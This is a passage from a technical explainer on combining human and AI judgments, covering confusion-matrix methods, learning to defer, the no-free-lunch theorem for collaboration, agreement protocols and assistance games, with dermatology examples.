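If the true answers are known, one can estimate the matrix by counting, for example, what share of the lesions that turned out to be melanomas the doctor called melanomas, moles and so on. But the matrix for 16 classes has 256 entries, and a small sample leaves most of them with little or no data. Kerrigan and colleagues therefore start by assuming that the person is about as accurate as the model and spreads errors evenly over the wrong classes, then revise this assumption using the data. As few as ten labelled images were enough for a useful combination. With so few, most of the matrix must still be the starting assumption, so the method is mainly using the person's overall accuracy.

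When nobody knows the true answers, the method uses expectation-maximisation. It estimates the probability of each true class for each image from its current settings, then re-estimates the person's matrix and the model's calibration as if those probabilities were correct, repeating both steps until the estimates barely change. This needed more human answers but also outperformed both the person and the model. It cannot distinguish a mistake that the person and the model share from a right answer.

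Calibration matters because the rule multiplies the model's probabilities by the person's record. Kerrigan and colleagues created versions of a model that gave identical answers with more or less confidence. Combining a person with a very overconfident version produced roughly the model's error rate, because the person could rarely overrule it. With a very underconfident version, the error rate approached the person's. The calibrated version did better than either. Combining only the two labels, without the probabilities, was not effective on CIFAR-10H.

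The independence assumption is harder to satisfy. The matrix treats the doctor as equally likely to miss an obvious melanoma and an obscure one. If the doctor and the model both tend to miss the obscure ones, their agreement on "benign" is weaker evidence than the formula implies. Kerrigan and colleagues found only weak dependence in their two collections of everyday photographs, but these may be a poor guide to skin lesions, where experienced dermatologists did badly on the images that the networks got wrong.

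An alternative is to train a second model to predict the truth from the first model's probabilities and the person's answer. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) calls this model-based combination. The second model can learn how the two parties' errors are correlated, so it does not have to assume independence. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) uses logistic regression, a simple model of this kind, to weigh the confidence of any number of people and language models. The paper's conditions for the team to outperform every member are that the members' confidence is well calibrated and that they find different cases difficult. In Kerrigan and colleagues' tests, logistic regression sometimes made slightly fewer errors than the matrix method, but it needed far more labelled examples.

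### When a second answer is worth having

If every decision combines a human answer with a model's, a person has to spend time on every case. *Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020) describes a system in which the model processes each case first and then decides whether to request a human answer, which carries a penalty. Researchers call this approach learning to complement.

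One version calculates the value of information. It needs estimates of the truth given the case, of the person's likely answer, and of the truth given both the case and that answer. For the doctor who detects 80% of malignant lesions and wrongly flags 10% of benign ones, the calculation is simple. If the model's probability of malignancy is 0.3, answering "benign" without the doctor is right 70% of the time, while asking the doctor and combining the answers is right 87% of the time (0.24 + 0.63). If a right answer is worth 1, the doctor is worth asking when the fee is below 0.17.

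A doctor's opinion is worth asking for only if it could change the decision. If the model's probability of malignancy is 0.05, the doctor's answer can't change it. Even if the doctor answered "malignant", the combined probability would be only 0.30 and the decision would still be "benign".

Wilder and colleagues compared training the parts of such a system separately with training them together to minimise the team's total loss, including fees. In joint training, the model's prediction has little effect on the loss in cases where the system is likely to ask a person, so training improves the model mainly on the other cases.

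They tested this on galaxy images that volunteers had classified and on 127 slides of lymph nodes, which pathologists had checked for breast cancer under time pressure. On the galaxies, joint training reduced the loss of the value-of-information systems by an average of 39% for very simple networks and about 9% for slightly larger ones. On the slides, the average reductions were about 5% and under 2%. More than two-thirds of the pathologists' errors fell in a group containing a tenth of the slides. Joint training lowered the model's error rate in that group from 29% to zero, but the model made more errors where the pathologists were almost perfect. This is the pattern one would hope for, although the group contained only about 13 slides.

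The gains were larger when the model was small or when missed cancers counted double. A small model has to get some cases wrong, so which ones it gets wrong matters more. By the same reasoning, joint training should matter less as models improve.

Wilder and colleagues also built a version that in effect performs triage, since it adopts the person's answer unchanged whenever it asks for one. They found that this worked better than training it to combine the answers.

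### Choosing whether to combine

In several later systems, a gate explicitly selects the model alone, a person alone, or both together for each case. One of these systems, LECODU, also determines how many people to involve, but selects those people at random.

*Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents CL2DC, a system that picks a specific expert. With two experts, its gate has five options: the AI alone, either expert alone, or the AI combined with either expert. Without a constraint, the gate would send almost every case to people, because experts are usually more accurate than the model. Training therefore adds a penalty whenever coverage, the share of cases the AI handles alone, falls below a target.

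The researchers compared methods by the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, which summarises accuracy over the whole range from people only to AI only. On three datasets with answers from real annotators, the scores were:

| Method | Tissue images | Chest X-rays | Mouse bone images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferral to a chosen expert | 87.9 | 90.1 | 82.3 |
| LECODU | 85.7 | 88.2 | 82.5 |
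| CL2DC | 88.9 | 91.5 | 85.3 |

Deferring to a chosen expert beat LECODU on two of the three datasets, even though LECODU could combine answers. One of the three pathologists who labelled the tissue images was right 99% of the time, so choosing the right person helped more than being able to combine a random person's answer with the model's.

The researchers also tested the system without combination and then without deferral. On galaxy images with simulated experts, removing combination did more harm than removing deferral when the AI handled most cases. On the mouse bone images, where the experts were all 84% to 86% accurate, removing deferral did more harm above 60% coverage. The full system was usually better than both reduced versions, but neither option was clearly more valuable.

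*DeCoDe* (He, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses a gate that works from named features, such as a bird's wing colour, so that people can understand its choices. A user can see which features led to a deferral and correct any that are wrong. On a 256-class set of celebrity faces, where the underlying model was only 35% accurate, DeCoDe was the only method that kept improving as people took part in more cases. On bird photographs with fairly reliable simulated experts, it did slightly worse than one deferral method when few cases involved a person.

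The basic version of DeCoDe's training rule teaches the gate to use the AI alone when the AI was right, a person alone when only the person was right, and both together when neither was right. This is rather strange, because it makes combination a last resort for the hardest cases, where two wrong answers are least likely to help. A softer version, also described by He and colleagues, spreads the training signal over all three options.

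The group that built CL2DC later created PecMan, the medical-imaging system with separate models for different groups of patients. Zhang and colleagues report that PecMan outperformed LECODU on all four of their datasets, scoring 97.6 against 94.6 on skin lesions. The scores measure how well each system separates positive from negative cases over the range of coverage. Combining the models' predictions with the clinician's answer helped even when a clinician took part in every case.

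### Working with someone new

A combining rule fitted to one doctor may be wrong for another. *L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2026) groups the people in its training data by their typical mistakes and trains a separate combining model for each group. One group might confuse horses with deer, while another confuses trucks with cars. A new user labels a small set of images with known answers, about 20 per class, and the system assigns the user to the group whose mistakes most resemble their own.

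On one set of everyday photographs, the system revised the labels of 80 test users and raised their average accuracy from 83.6% to 98.9%. On clothing images, it raised the average accuracy of 182 users from 66.2% to 87.8%. In a simulation with three distinct kinds of user, matching raised average accuracy from 88.0% to 96.8%, while using one combining model for everybody lowered it to 83.5% and made 10 of the 15 users less accurate.

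The system excludes anyone who is more accurate than its base model on the small labelled set. Pitawela and colleagues added this condition after the system lowered a pathologist's accuracy from 99.6% to 99.3%. This is sensible, but it rules out some people whose answers would be most useful. Kerrigan and colleagues obtained large gains from people who were more accurate than the model.

L2CU was also right in some cases where both the user and the base model were wrong. These made up 0.05% to 0.13% of cases on three datasets and 4.29% on the clothing images. The clothing figure may be unreliable, because the breakdown it comes from implies that users were right about 89% of the time, compared with 66.2% in the main results.

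A more general problem with much of this evidence is that the people are simulated. DeCoDe's experts make errors at random, and L2CU generates its test users' answers from real people's confusion matrices. In both cases, an obvious melanoma would be as likely to fool the simulated person as an obscure one. Within each class, the simulated people's errors are therefore independent of the model's. Combining rules rely on this independence, but real doctors' errors may not be independent in this way. Zhang and colleagues, who also simulated clinicians in PecMan's tests, warn that random errors are a simplification. CL2DC's results with real annotators are more persuasive, although its advantage over choosing a good expert was only 1 to 3 points.

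### The no-free-lunch theorem

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that, for yes-or-no questions, only trivial combining rules are safe for every calibrated doctor and every calibrated model.

In their setting, two or more parties each give a calibrated probability. A collaboration strategy is any fixed function that takes only these probabilities and returns a yes or a no. The theorem uses two definitions:

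- A strategy is **reliable** if, in every possible setting with calibrated parties, it is at least as accurate as the least accurate party.
- A strategy is **non-collaborative** if there is one party whose answer it always gives, as long as every party's probability is strictly between 0 and 1. When that party's probability is exactly 0.5, the strategy must always return the same fixed answer.

A collaboration strategy is reliable if the team never does worse than its worst member, which is a low standard. The theorem is that every reliable strategy is non-collaborative. Averaging the two parties' probabilities is not reliable, and neither is following the more confident party. A router that compares only the two parties' confidence on each case is therefore not guaranteed to be reliable.

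The odds calculation that produced 0.64 can fail in the same way. Consider a clinic with 20 lesions, of which 4 are malignant, so the starting probability is again 0.2:

| Lesions | Truth | Doctor's probability | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Benign | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | Malignant | 0.4 | 1 |
| 2 | Malignant | 1 | 0.4 |
| 13 | Benign | 0 | 0 |

The doctor and the model are both calibrated. Each gives 0.4 to five lesions, two of which are malignant. Each alone misses those two and is right on 18 of the 20 lesions, or 90%. Both give 0.4 to the same three benign lesions, and the odds calculation combines these answers into 0.64 and wrongly calls all three malignant. It is right on 17 of the 20, or 85%, which is worse than either alone. With independent signs, the same calculation raised accuracy from 80% to 85.6%.

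Peng and colleagues prove the general result by constructing examples like this one. A strategy that does not always follow the doctor must contradict the doctor at some pair of probabilities. They construct a set of cases in which that pair occurs only when the strategy's answer is wrong. They then add other cases that keep the doctor and the model calibrated, in proportions that make the strategy less accurate than the doctor and no more accurate than the model. If the strategy does not always follow the model either, they construct a second set in which it is less accurate than the model and no more accurate than the doctor. Mixing the two sets in equal parts keeps the doctor and the model calibrated and averages the accuracies from the two sets, so the strategy is less accurate than both. They handle probabilities of exactly 0.5 in a separate step.

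There is an exception when one party is certain. If a calibrated doctor gives a probability of exactly 1, the lesion is malignant whatever the model's estimate. A clinic can therefore safely let the model decide by default and let the doctor overrule it only when certain, or the other way round. Near-certainty isn't enough, because a doctor who gives 0.95 is right on 95% of such lesions overall but could be wrong on most of those where the model disagrees. Few people or models can justify a probability of exactly 1, so this rule works best for catching obvious mistakes, such as when a model mistakes a smudge on the lens for a lesion.

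The theorem rules out a guarantee based on calibration alone, for fixed rules, two classes and plain accuracy. It does not imply that combining usually fails. Peng and colleagues leave open whether a similar result holds for more classes. When performance is measured by squared error, averaging the parties' probabilities is never worse than relying on the worst party.

### What it takes to escape the theorem

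One way to avoid this problem is to know that the parties' errors are independent. Under Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, if jurors vote independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority is more accurate than any one juror. In the example of the 20 lesions, the errors aren't independent, because the doctor and the model are uncertain about exactly the same three benign lesions. The confusion-matrix method also assumes independence, so its guarantee depends on that assumption being true.

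The other way is to collect data on how the parties behave together. If the clinic had recorded both estimates and the outcome for many such lesions, it would have noticed that lesions with two estimates of 0.4 were always benign. A rule learned from those records would get all 20 lesions right. Deferral methods that learn from a person's past answers avoid the theorem's limits in this way, as do second models that take both answers as inputs. Peng and colleagues think joint data is the more promising approach for people and AI, because nobody can make a doctor's errors independent of a model's.

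Knowing something weaker about the errors may also be enough. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that if the AI's errors are negatively correlated with the person's, a decision-maker can construct strategies that guarantee higher expected utility. Negative correlation means that when one party's estimate is too high, the other's tends to be too low.

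Joint data can also show whether a combination is worth building. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares the best possible decisions from one party's answers with the best possible from both parties' answers. The difference is the most that any rule could gain by adding the second party's answers. It is 5.6 percentage points in the example with independent signs and 10 points for the 20 lesions, where the odds calculation lost 5. If the difference were small, a hospital could stop looking for a better rule. For real images and text, Guo and colleagues have to estimate the difference by training one predictor on both sets of answers and another on a single set, so the estimate depends on how good those predictors are.

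### Answers that are not classes

Nearly all of these methods are for classification. A confusion matrix requires a fixed list of answers and enough past cases to estimate how often a person mistakes one for another. Kerrigan and colleagues caution that their results come only from images and may not carry over to answering questions or solving problems. Pitawela and colleagues also tested L2CU on news articles, but the task was still to assign each article to one of a few topics.

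Numerical estimates are easier to combine, since one can average them or weight them by each party's past errors. Wilder and colleagues expect that their approach would need only minor changes to handle such estimates. Written answers are much harder to combine. If a doctor and a model each write a treatment plan, there is no list of possible plans and no probability to multiply. One cannot average a plan to operate with a plan to wait, so somebody has to read both and work out why they differ to produce a single plan.

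## Joint decisions reached by exchange

A doctor and a model can also reach a joint answer by repeatedly exchanging and revising their individual answers until they agree. The theory of such exchanges first dealt with two ideal reasoners, decades before anyone proposed that one could be a machine learning model.

### Why ideal reasoners cannot agree to disagree

A prior is the probability someone gives an event before seeing any evidence, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then the posteriors are equal, even if the two people have quite different evidence.

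In Aumann's illustration, two people consider every possible bias of a coin equally likely, and each privately tosses it once. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they announce these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both revise their estimates to 1/2.

The proof starts from the smallest set of possibilities that is common knowledge between the two people. Each person's posterior must be the same number everywhere in that set, or it would not be common knowledge, so it equals the probability of the event over the whole set. The event has only one probability over the set, so the two posteriors are equal.

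It isn't enough for each to know the other's posterior. To adapt another of Aumann's examples, suppose a lesion is one of four equally likely types, of which types 1 and 4 are malignant. The doctor can tell only whether it is one of types 1 and 2 or one of types 3 and 4. The model can tell only whether it is type 4. If the lesion is type 1, the doctor's probability of malignancy is 1/2 and the model's is 1/3. Each can work out the other's figure, yet they differ. A conversation resolves this:

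1. The model announces 1/3, which rules out type 4 for both of them.
2. The doctor repeats 1/2. If the lesion had been type 3, she would now have said 0.
3. The model therefore rules out type 3 and moves to 1/2.

The doctor's number never changed, but repeating it gave the model new information. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proved that such exchanges always end in agreement if each party can distinguish only a finite number of possibilities. But they can be slow, because for any number n, there is an example in which both parties repeat the same conflicting figures for n − 1 steps and agree only at step n.

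Aaronson showed in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) that two ideal reasoners who take turns announcing their estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1 need at most 1/(δε²) messages to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. This limit does not depend on how much either of them knows. It holds, up to a constant factor, even if each only describes their estimate as "high", "low" or "medium" relative to that of an imagined listener who hears the whole conversation but has no private evidence.

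These theorems assume that both parties start from the same prior, report honestly and update perfectly on everything they hear. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) adds that Aumann's proof also requires the shared prior and the correct updating to be common knowledge. A dermatologist and a neural network are far from meeting these conditions. Aumann acknowledged that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree strongly, perhaps because each suspects the other of systematic bias.

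Aaronson shows that ideal reasoners would seem strange. If two of them, Bob and Alice, are discussing an event, and Bob gives it a 5% chance and Alice replies that she gives it 90%, she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average. In the forecasting tasks described earlier, people moved less than halfway towards the advice they received.

The calculations are also a problem. Aaronson devised a way for parties with limited computing power to imitate ideal reasoners, but its running time is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is a billion when the tolerances δ and ε are both 0.1.

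### A protocol for people and models

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, replace perfect rationality with a calibration condition that an algorithm can meet. Their protocol handles a long series of cases. For each one:

1. The model and the person each examine their own evidence.
2. The model states a probability.
3. The person replies with a probability of her own.
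4. If the two figures are within ε, the conversation ends and the latest figure stands. Otherwise the model revises its estimate, the person responds, and so on.
5. Both learn the true outcome before the next case.

The condition is called conversation calibration. It requires each party's estimates to be calibrated separately for each round and for each value of the other party's last estimate. For example, among all lesions where the doctor has just said 0.3 and the model replies 0.6 in the third round, 60% must be malignant. Formally, for every round k in which the model speaks and every pair of values v and v′,

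Σₜ 1{model says v in round k} · 1{person said v′ in round k − 1} · (v − yₜ) = 0

where yₜ is the outcome of case t and the sum covers the cases whose conversations reach round k. The person must meet the same condition in her own rounds. In practice, the other party's estimates are grouped into ranges. Each party has to take account of only the last thing it heard, whereas an ideal reasoner would use the whole conversation.

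This condition makes disagreement productive. On the lesions in the example, the doctor's 0.3 has an average squared error of 0.33 and the model's 0.6 has one of 0.24. The improvement, 0.09, is the square of the gap between the estimates. A reply that differs from the previous estimate by more than ε therefore reduces the error on those cases by at least ε². As long as at least a share δ of the cases remain unsettled, the average error over all cases falls by at least δε² per round. Since it starts no higher than 1 and cannot go below 0, this can happen at most 1/(ε²δ) times. Real calibration is imperfect, and with enough cases to keep its errors small, the bound becomes

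rounds ≤ 2/(ε²δ)

on all but a share δ of the cases. If both tolerances are 0.1, this is 2/(0.01 × 0.1) = 2,000. The guarantee is that on 90% of lesions, the doctor and the model will be within 0.1 of each other after at most 2,000 rounds. At ten seconds a round, that could take more than five hours for a single lesion.

Most conversations should be much shorter than the bound, which allows for first estimates that are always certain and always wrong. If the first estimates have an average squared error of 0.25, which anyone can achieve by always saying 0.5, the same argument gives a bound of 500 rounds, still far too many for a clinic.

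Computer scientists nevertheless call this tractable, because the requirements grow only as a fixed power of 1/ε and 1/δ. The number of rounds does not depend on the size of the image or on how much the doctor knows about the patient. To become well enough calibrated, the parties need on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) past cases. The same expression appears in the exponent of Aaronson's running time, where it makes the calculation impossible, but here it means that roughly a billion cases are needed. Every case would need a known outcome, and many moles have none because dermatologists do not biopsy every one that looks harmless.

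Collina and colleagues also give an algorithm that adds conversation calibration to any existing model. It leaves the model's first answer unchanged. In later rounds, it bases its reply on past outcomes, which it records separately for each round and each range of the doctor's last estimate. It does not use the image again for these later replies, so they are more corrections to the doctor's estimate than discussion of the lesion.

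No algorithm can make the doctor conversation-calibrated. If she double-counts shared evidence, she might put the chance of malignancy at 0.84 whenever she and the model have both arrived at 0.7 from the same features. Only 70% of those lesions would be malignant, so she would not be calibrated and the guarantee would no longer apply.

Another version of the protocol covers choices such as whether to operate or wait. The parties exchange recommended actions instead of probabilities, and stop when each considers the other's recommendation within ε of the best available, on a scale of usefulness from 0 to 1. The limit is then 1/(εδ) + 1 rounds, or 101 with the same tolerances. However, the doctor has to choose from a fixed list of actions, and the bound on the number of past cases grows with the fifth power of the list's length.

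### Agreement without knowledge

Two parties can agree and still miss what their combined evidence would show. Suppose a doctor and a model each hold one random bit, 0 or 1, and the lesion is malignant only when the bits match, and always when they do. Whichever bit the doctor holds, the model's is equally likely to match it or not, so she puts the probability of malignancy at 0.5. The model's estimate is also 0.5, for the same reason. They agree at once, but their estimates reveal nothing about either bit. If either had shared its bit, the diagnosis would have been certain.

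Kong and Schoenebeck (2022) call this a false consensus in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*. Calibration does not prevent it, because half of the lesions are malignant and 0.5 is a perfectly calibrated answer. A blood-test result might be harmless in patients who take a certain drug but alarming in those who don't. Something similar could happen there if the model has only the result and the doctor knows only whether the patient takes the drug.

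The loss can be much larger. In an example based on a proof in *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026), two parties each receive a random number from 0 to 99 and have to name the last two digits of the sum. A correct answer of 00 is worth slightly more than any other correct answer. To each party, all 100 answers are equally likely, so both recommend 00 immediately and never change their minds. They are right 1% of the time, although either could have solved the problem by telling the other its number.

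Agreement can also be temporary, since a further message may reopen the disagreement. Bedaywi and colleagues therefore study lasting agreement, which no further exchange of recommendations can disturb. In the worst case, the number of rounds needed to reach it grows in proportion to the number of things a party might have observed, even though sending the observation itself would take exponentially fewer bits.

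### When a conversation recovers the pooled answer

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis knew that parties could agree on a worse answer than they would reach by pooling their evidence, but showed that this is rare when the parties announce exact probabilities. This is probably because an exact figure, such as 0.41387, usually identifies the evidence that produced it. Rounding to the nearest tenth hides that evidence.

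Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, found that parties who nearly agree are also close to the pooled answer if their evidence remains substitutable however much of it the conversation has revealed. This condition does not depend on exact figures. Two pieces of evidence are substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already has the other. The two bits are the opposite, since they settle the answer together but each is useless without the other.

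Kong and Schoenebeck reach a similar result when the parties' evidence is independent given the true outcome. The earlier example made the same assumption when the doctor and the model checked for different signs and their two estimates of 0.4 combined into 0.64. If the model outputs 0.4, the doctor can infer that it found its sign, so she replies 0.64. The model can then infer that she found hers and also moves to 0.64, so both reach the pooled answer without describing either sign.

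Ordinary models do not have access to the joint distribution that such inferences require. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets the more modest target of matching the best predictor of a given type that uses both parties' evidence. It shows that a conversation can do this if the predictors meet a "weak learning" condition. This condition requires that whenever some predictor with all the evidence does better than a constant guess, some predictor with only one party's evidence also does better, even if only slightly. Linear predictors, which add up weighted features, meet this condition.

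Collina and colleagues construct a case where the best predictors for each party alone and for both together are all linear, but no rule that merges the two initial predictions can match the pooled predictor. Under this guarantee, a conversation can. The guarantee doesn't help with the two bits, because the best linear predictor that has both bits still predicts 0.5. The conversation matches that predictor, and the parties remain ignorant.

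A better approach to such cases is to exchange evidence as well as conclusions. Bedaywi and colleagues give an algorithm that sorts each party's possible observations into a few groups, and each party then reports which groups its observation belongs to. If some short conversation would lead to good decisions, the algorithm takes a reasonable time to find one that is nearly as good. The length of this conversation does not depend on how many observations are possible, but the conversation can be exponentially longer than the shortest one. Bedaywi and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm for perfect decisions can avoid this kind of growth in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The algorithm also needs the probability of every pair of observations, and no hospital has this information.

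### Acting together over time

In many shared tasks, the person and the machine take a series of actions instead of settling a single question, and only the person knows the goal at the start. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues formalised this in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) as what researchers now call an assistance game. Both parties act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on the goal. The machine starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates these probabilities as it observes the person's actions.

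A person who understands this will sometimes act in order to teach. Stuart Russell gives an example in *Human Compatible* (2019). Harriet can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. A robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Harriet values a paperclip at 45 cents and a staple at 55 cents, but the robot does not know this. If she thought only about her own turn, she would make two staples, worth $1.10. The robot would conclude that she strongly prefers staples and make 90 more, for a total of $50.60. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.

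Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an assistance game, although it has two players, reduces to a problem with one decision-maker. This decision-maker is a hypothetical coordinator who can see everything except the goal. At each step, the coordinator chooses an action for the machine and gives the person a rule that assigns an action to every possible goal. The person, who knows the true goal, takes the action the rule assigns to it. The coordinator observes that action and updates the probability of each goal. The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the standard model of a single agent that acts over time without seeing everything that matters.

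The reduction works because the machine has no private information, so the person can always work out what it believes. The resulting problem is still hard, because with 5 possible actions and 20 possible goals, the coordinator has 5²⁰ (about 95 trillion) rules to choose from at each step. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update for Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik and colleagues (2018) avoided searching through all the rules by having the person, who knows the goal, pick the best action for it directly.

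A doctor and a model treating a patient over several months usually each have private information. The doctor talks to the patient, and the model processes scans that the doctor may not have time to study. Unless they share everything, nobody has all the information that both are using, and the coordinator's method no longer works. Each party needs a plan that covers every sequence of observations it might make, and the two plans have to work together. With two possible observations and two actions per step, a five-step plan has to cover 31 situations. Each party therefore has about 2 billion possible plans, which gives more than 4 × 10¹⁸ pairs.

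*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) proved that this problem is NEXP-complete, even with only two parties and a limited number of steps. This means that no algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time, a result that does not rely on unproven assumptions such as P ≠ NP. The comparable problem for a single decision-maker is PSPACE-complete, which researchers believe, but have not proved, is easier. Free and complete communication would turn the two-party problem into the single-party one, so the extra difficulty comes from what the parties cannot or do not tell each other.

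These are worst-case results, and approximate methods can do well on particular tasks. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build structures in Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant uses a neural network to predict the person's actions and the rewards, and searches ahead through possible moves as the game-playing program AlphaZero does. It outperformed assistants trained by imitation or by reinforcement learning without such planning, and it reduced the number of actions participants needed to finish a building. Because the assistant plans around a model of how people behave, it does not have to solve for both players' best strategies at once, but its success depends on how well that model fits the person it is helping.

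### Conversations with language models

Language models can exchange reasons and evidence in ordinary words, which should help with problems like the two bits. *Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration* (Lin, Tomlin and colleagues, 2024) tested this on tasks such as planning a day in a city, where the assistant has the information about places and the user has the preferences. Language models reached much worse decisions than human assistants, despite longer conversations. Those models are now several generations old, so the size of the gap is probably out of date.

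Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, gave 1,298 members of the public written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. On their own, the language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who discussed the scenarios with the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than a control group who used whatever sources they liked. Participants often left out details that the model needed, and did not always adopt its correct suggestions. Because the losses occurred in the conversation, a more knowledgeable model would not necessarily prevent them.

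One remedy is to break the decision into steps that the person can check. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 233 people who received advice from a language model while judging whether claims were true. For a claim about a trade agreement, for example, participants had to check separately whether it was a treaty, whether it extended the trading system to services, and whether every member of the World Trade Organization had joined it. The person still made the final decision, so this was sequential cooperation in several steps.

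Overall, participants who worked through the steps did no better than those who saw the advice and answered once. They did better than that group when the advice was misleading, apparently because the intermediate steps exposed its mistakes, but they also became less willing to rely on the model in general. The researchers then asked some participants to consider how useful each supporting document was, hoping they would take more care over the steps. These participants did worse, probably because the extra work overloaded them.

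## What complexity means for each form

An arrangement can be simple to run but hard to design. Averaging a doctor's estimate with a model's takes one line of arithmetic, but the doctor has to look at every lesion. If a router assigns each lesion to either the doctor or the model, she doesn't have to look at most of them, but finding the best router can be a very hard computational problem.

Complexity has at least four senses here: the structure of the interaction, the computation needed to find the best version of that interaction, the amount that has to be learned from data, and the human effort required. The three forms rank differently on each.

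### How often the person can change the outcome

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* describes the structure of human-in-the-loop systems using an oracle machine, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can pause at certain points, put a question to an outside source (the oracle) and continue with the answer. Here the oracle is the person. The program's designers cannot predict the person's answers, so the program has to work with any answer it gets. The theory does not assume that the answers are right or even consistent.

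The classification depends on the number of "real queries". A question is a real query if different answers leave different sets of final outputs possible. The option of stopping the program with no output does not count.

In trivial monitoring, the program makes no real queries, as when a route planner offers a driver one route to take or leave. In an endpoint action, the program makes exactly one query, and the answer is the output, as when the planner lists several routes and the driver picks one. In an involved interaction, the program makes more than one query, possibly with no limit set in advance. For example, the driver might say only that she wants to visit her sibling. The planner then asks when she is going, what she has to bring and who is coming with her, and each answer affects the next question. It might end by recommending the train.

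These classes do not measure how hard the questions are for a person. Suppose the planner asks 20 yes-or-no questions, all fixed in advance. It could instead work out a route for every combination of answers and ask the driver to pick one, which would make the process an endpoint action. This version is formally simpler, but a driver could not use it, because the list would have 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries and would take about 24 days to read without a break at two seconds per entry.

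The paper does not sort sequential cooperation, triage and joint decisions into these classes, so this mapping is an interpretation. When a model advises a doctor and she gives the diagnosis, the program makes one real query and outputs her answer. This is an endpoint action. The structure is the same when a router sends a case to the doctor, except that the query does not include the model's suggestion. When the model keeps a case, the program makes no query.

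Asking the doctor for a judgement before she sees the advice does not change the class if the program does not use that judgement, because she can still give any final diagnosis. If she can only approve or block the model's diagnosis, the arrangement is trivial monitoring, though her veto may still protect the patient.

With a combining rule, the program also asks the doctor once, but it then continues to calculate, so her answer is not the output. A combining rule therefore falls between an endpoint action and an involved interaction. The extra step matters even in theory, because a program that can reverse the oracle's answer can solve some problems that are impossible for one that must pass the answer on unchanged. A joint decision by exchange is an involved interaction, since each reply can depend on the previous one. Feedback that engineers use to retrain a model is outside the classification,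 which covers only systems in use.

Triage and one-off advice therefore have the simplest structure, combining rules come next, and exchanges are the most complex. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* treats this complexity as an advantage because, with the same person, a program that can ask more questions can solve more problems, and each question reveals something about what the program is doing. However, the benefit depends on the quality of the answers, and a tired doctor may answer the twentieth question worse than the first. It can also be hard to verify that the answers affect the decision, since a system could ask for the doctor's opinion and then ignore it, and she might never find out.

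### Dividing cases between a fixed model and a fixed person

If the model and the person are both fixed, the best division of cases is usually easy to find. The rule described earlier hands over the cases where the person would improve on the model by more than some threshold. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) proves that this rule is the best possible for any model and any limit on human time. Once someone has estimated the losses, a computer only has to sort the cases. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) uses a similar threshold to add deferral to an existing classifier.

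The threshold rule can fail if many cases look identical to the router. Suppose a doctor has time for 10 cases in every 100, and a router that sees only the patient's age group and the site of the lesion distinguishes three types on which she would do better than the model:

| Type | Cases per 100 | Gain in accuracy per case | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| B | 5 | 0.45 | 2.25 |
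| C | 5 | 0.45 | 2.25 |

The threshold rule hands over type A first, which has the highest gain per case. Only 4 more cases can then be handed over, too few to include all of type B or all of type C, so the total gain is 3 correct answers. Handing over B and C instead would gain 4.5.

With many types, choosing the best selection is a version of the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable set of items into a bag with a weight limit. This problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, prove that the connection to the knapsack problem makes it NP-hard to find the best classifier and router under a limit on human time, even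 with no restriction on the kind of model.

They also show that the difficulty disappears if the router can make random choices. In the example, it could hand over all of type A and a random four-fifths of type B, for a gain of 4.8. Random choices are unnecessary for most images, because two photographs are rarely identical.

### Training a model together with its router

The problem is much harder when the model can change too, because what the model should learn depends on which cases it will keep, and vice versa. If 20 of 100 training images will go to a doctor, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose them. Fitting the best model for any one choice may be easy, but there are too many choices to try them all.

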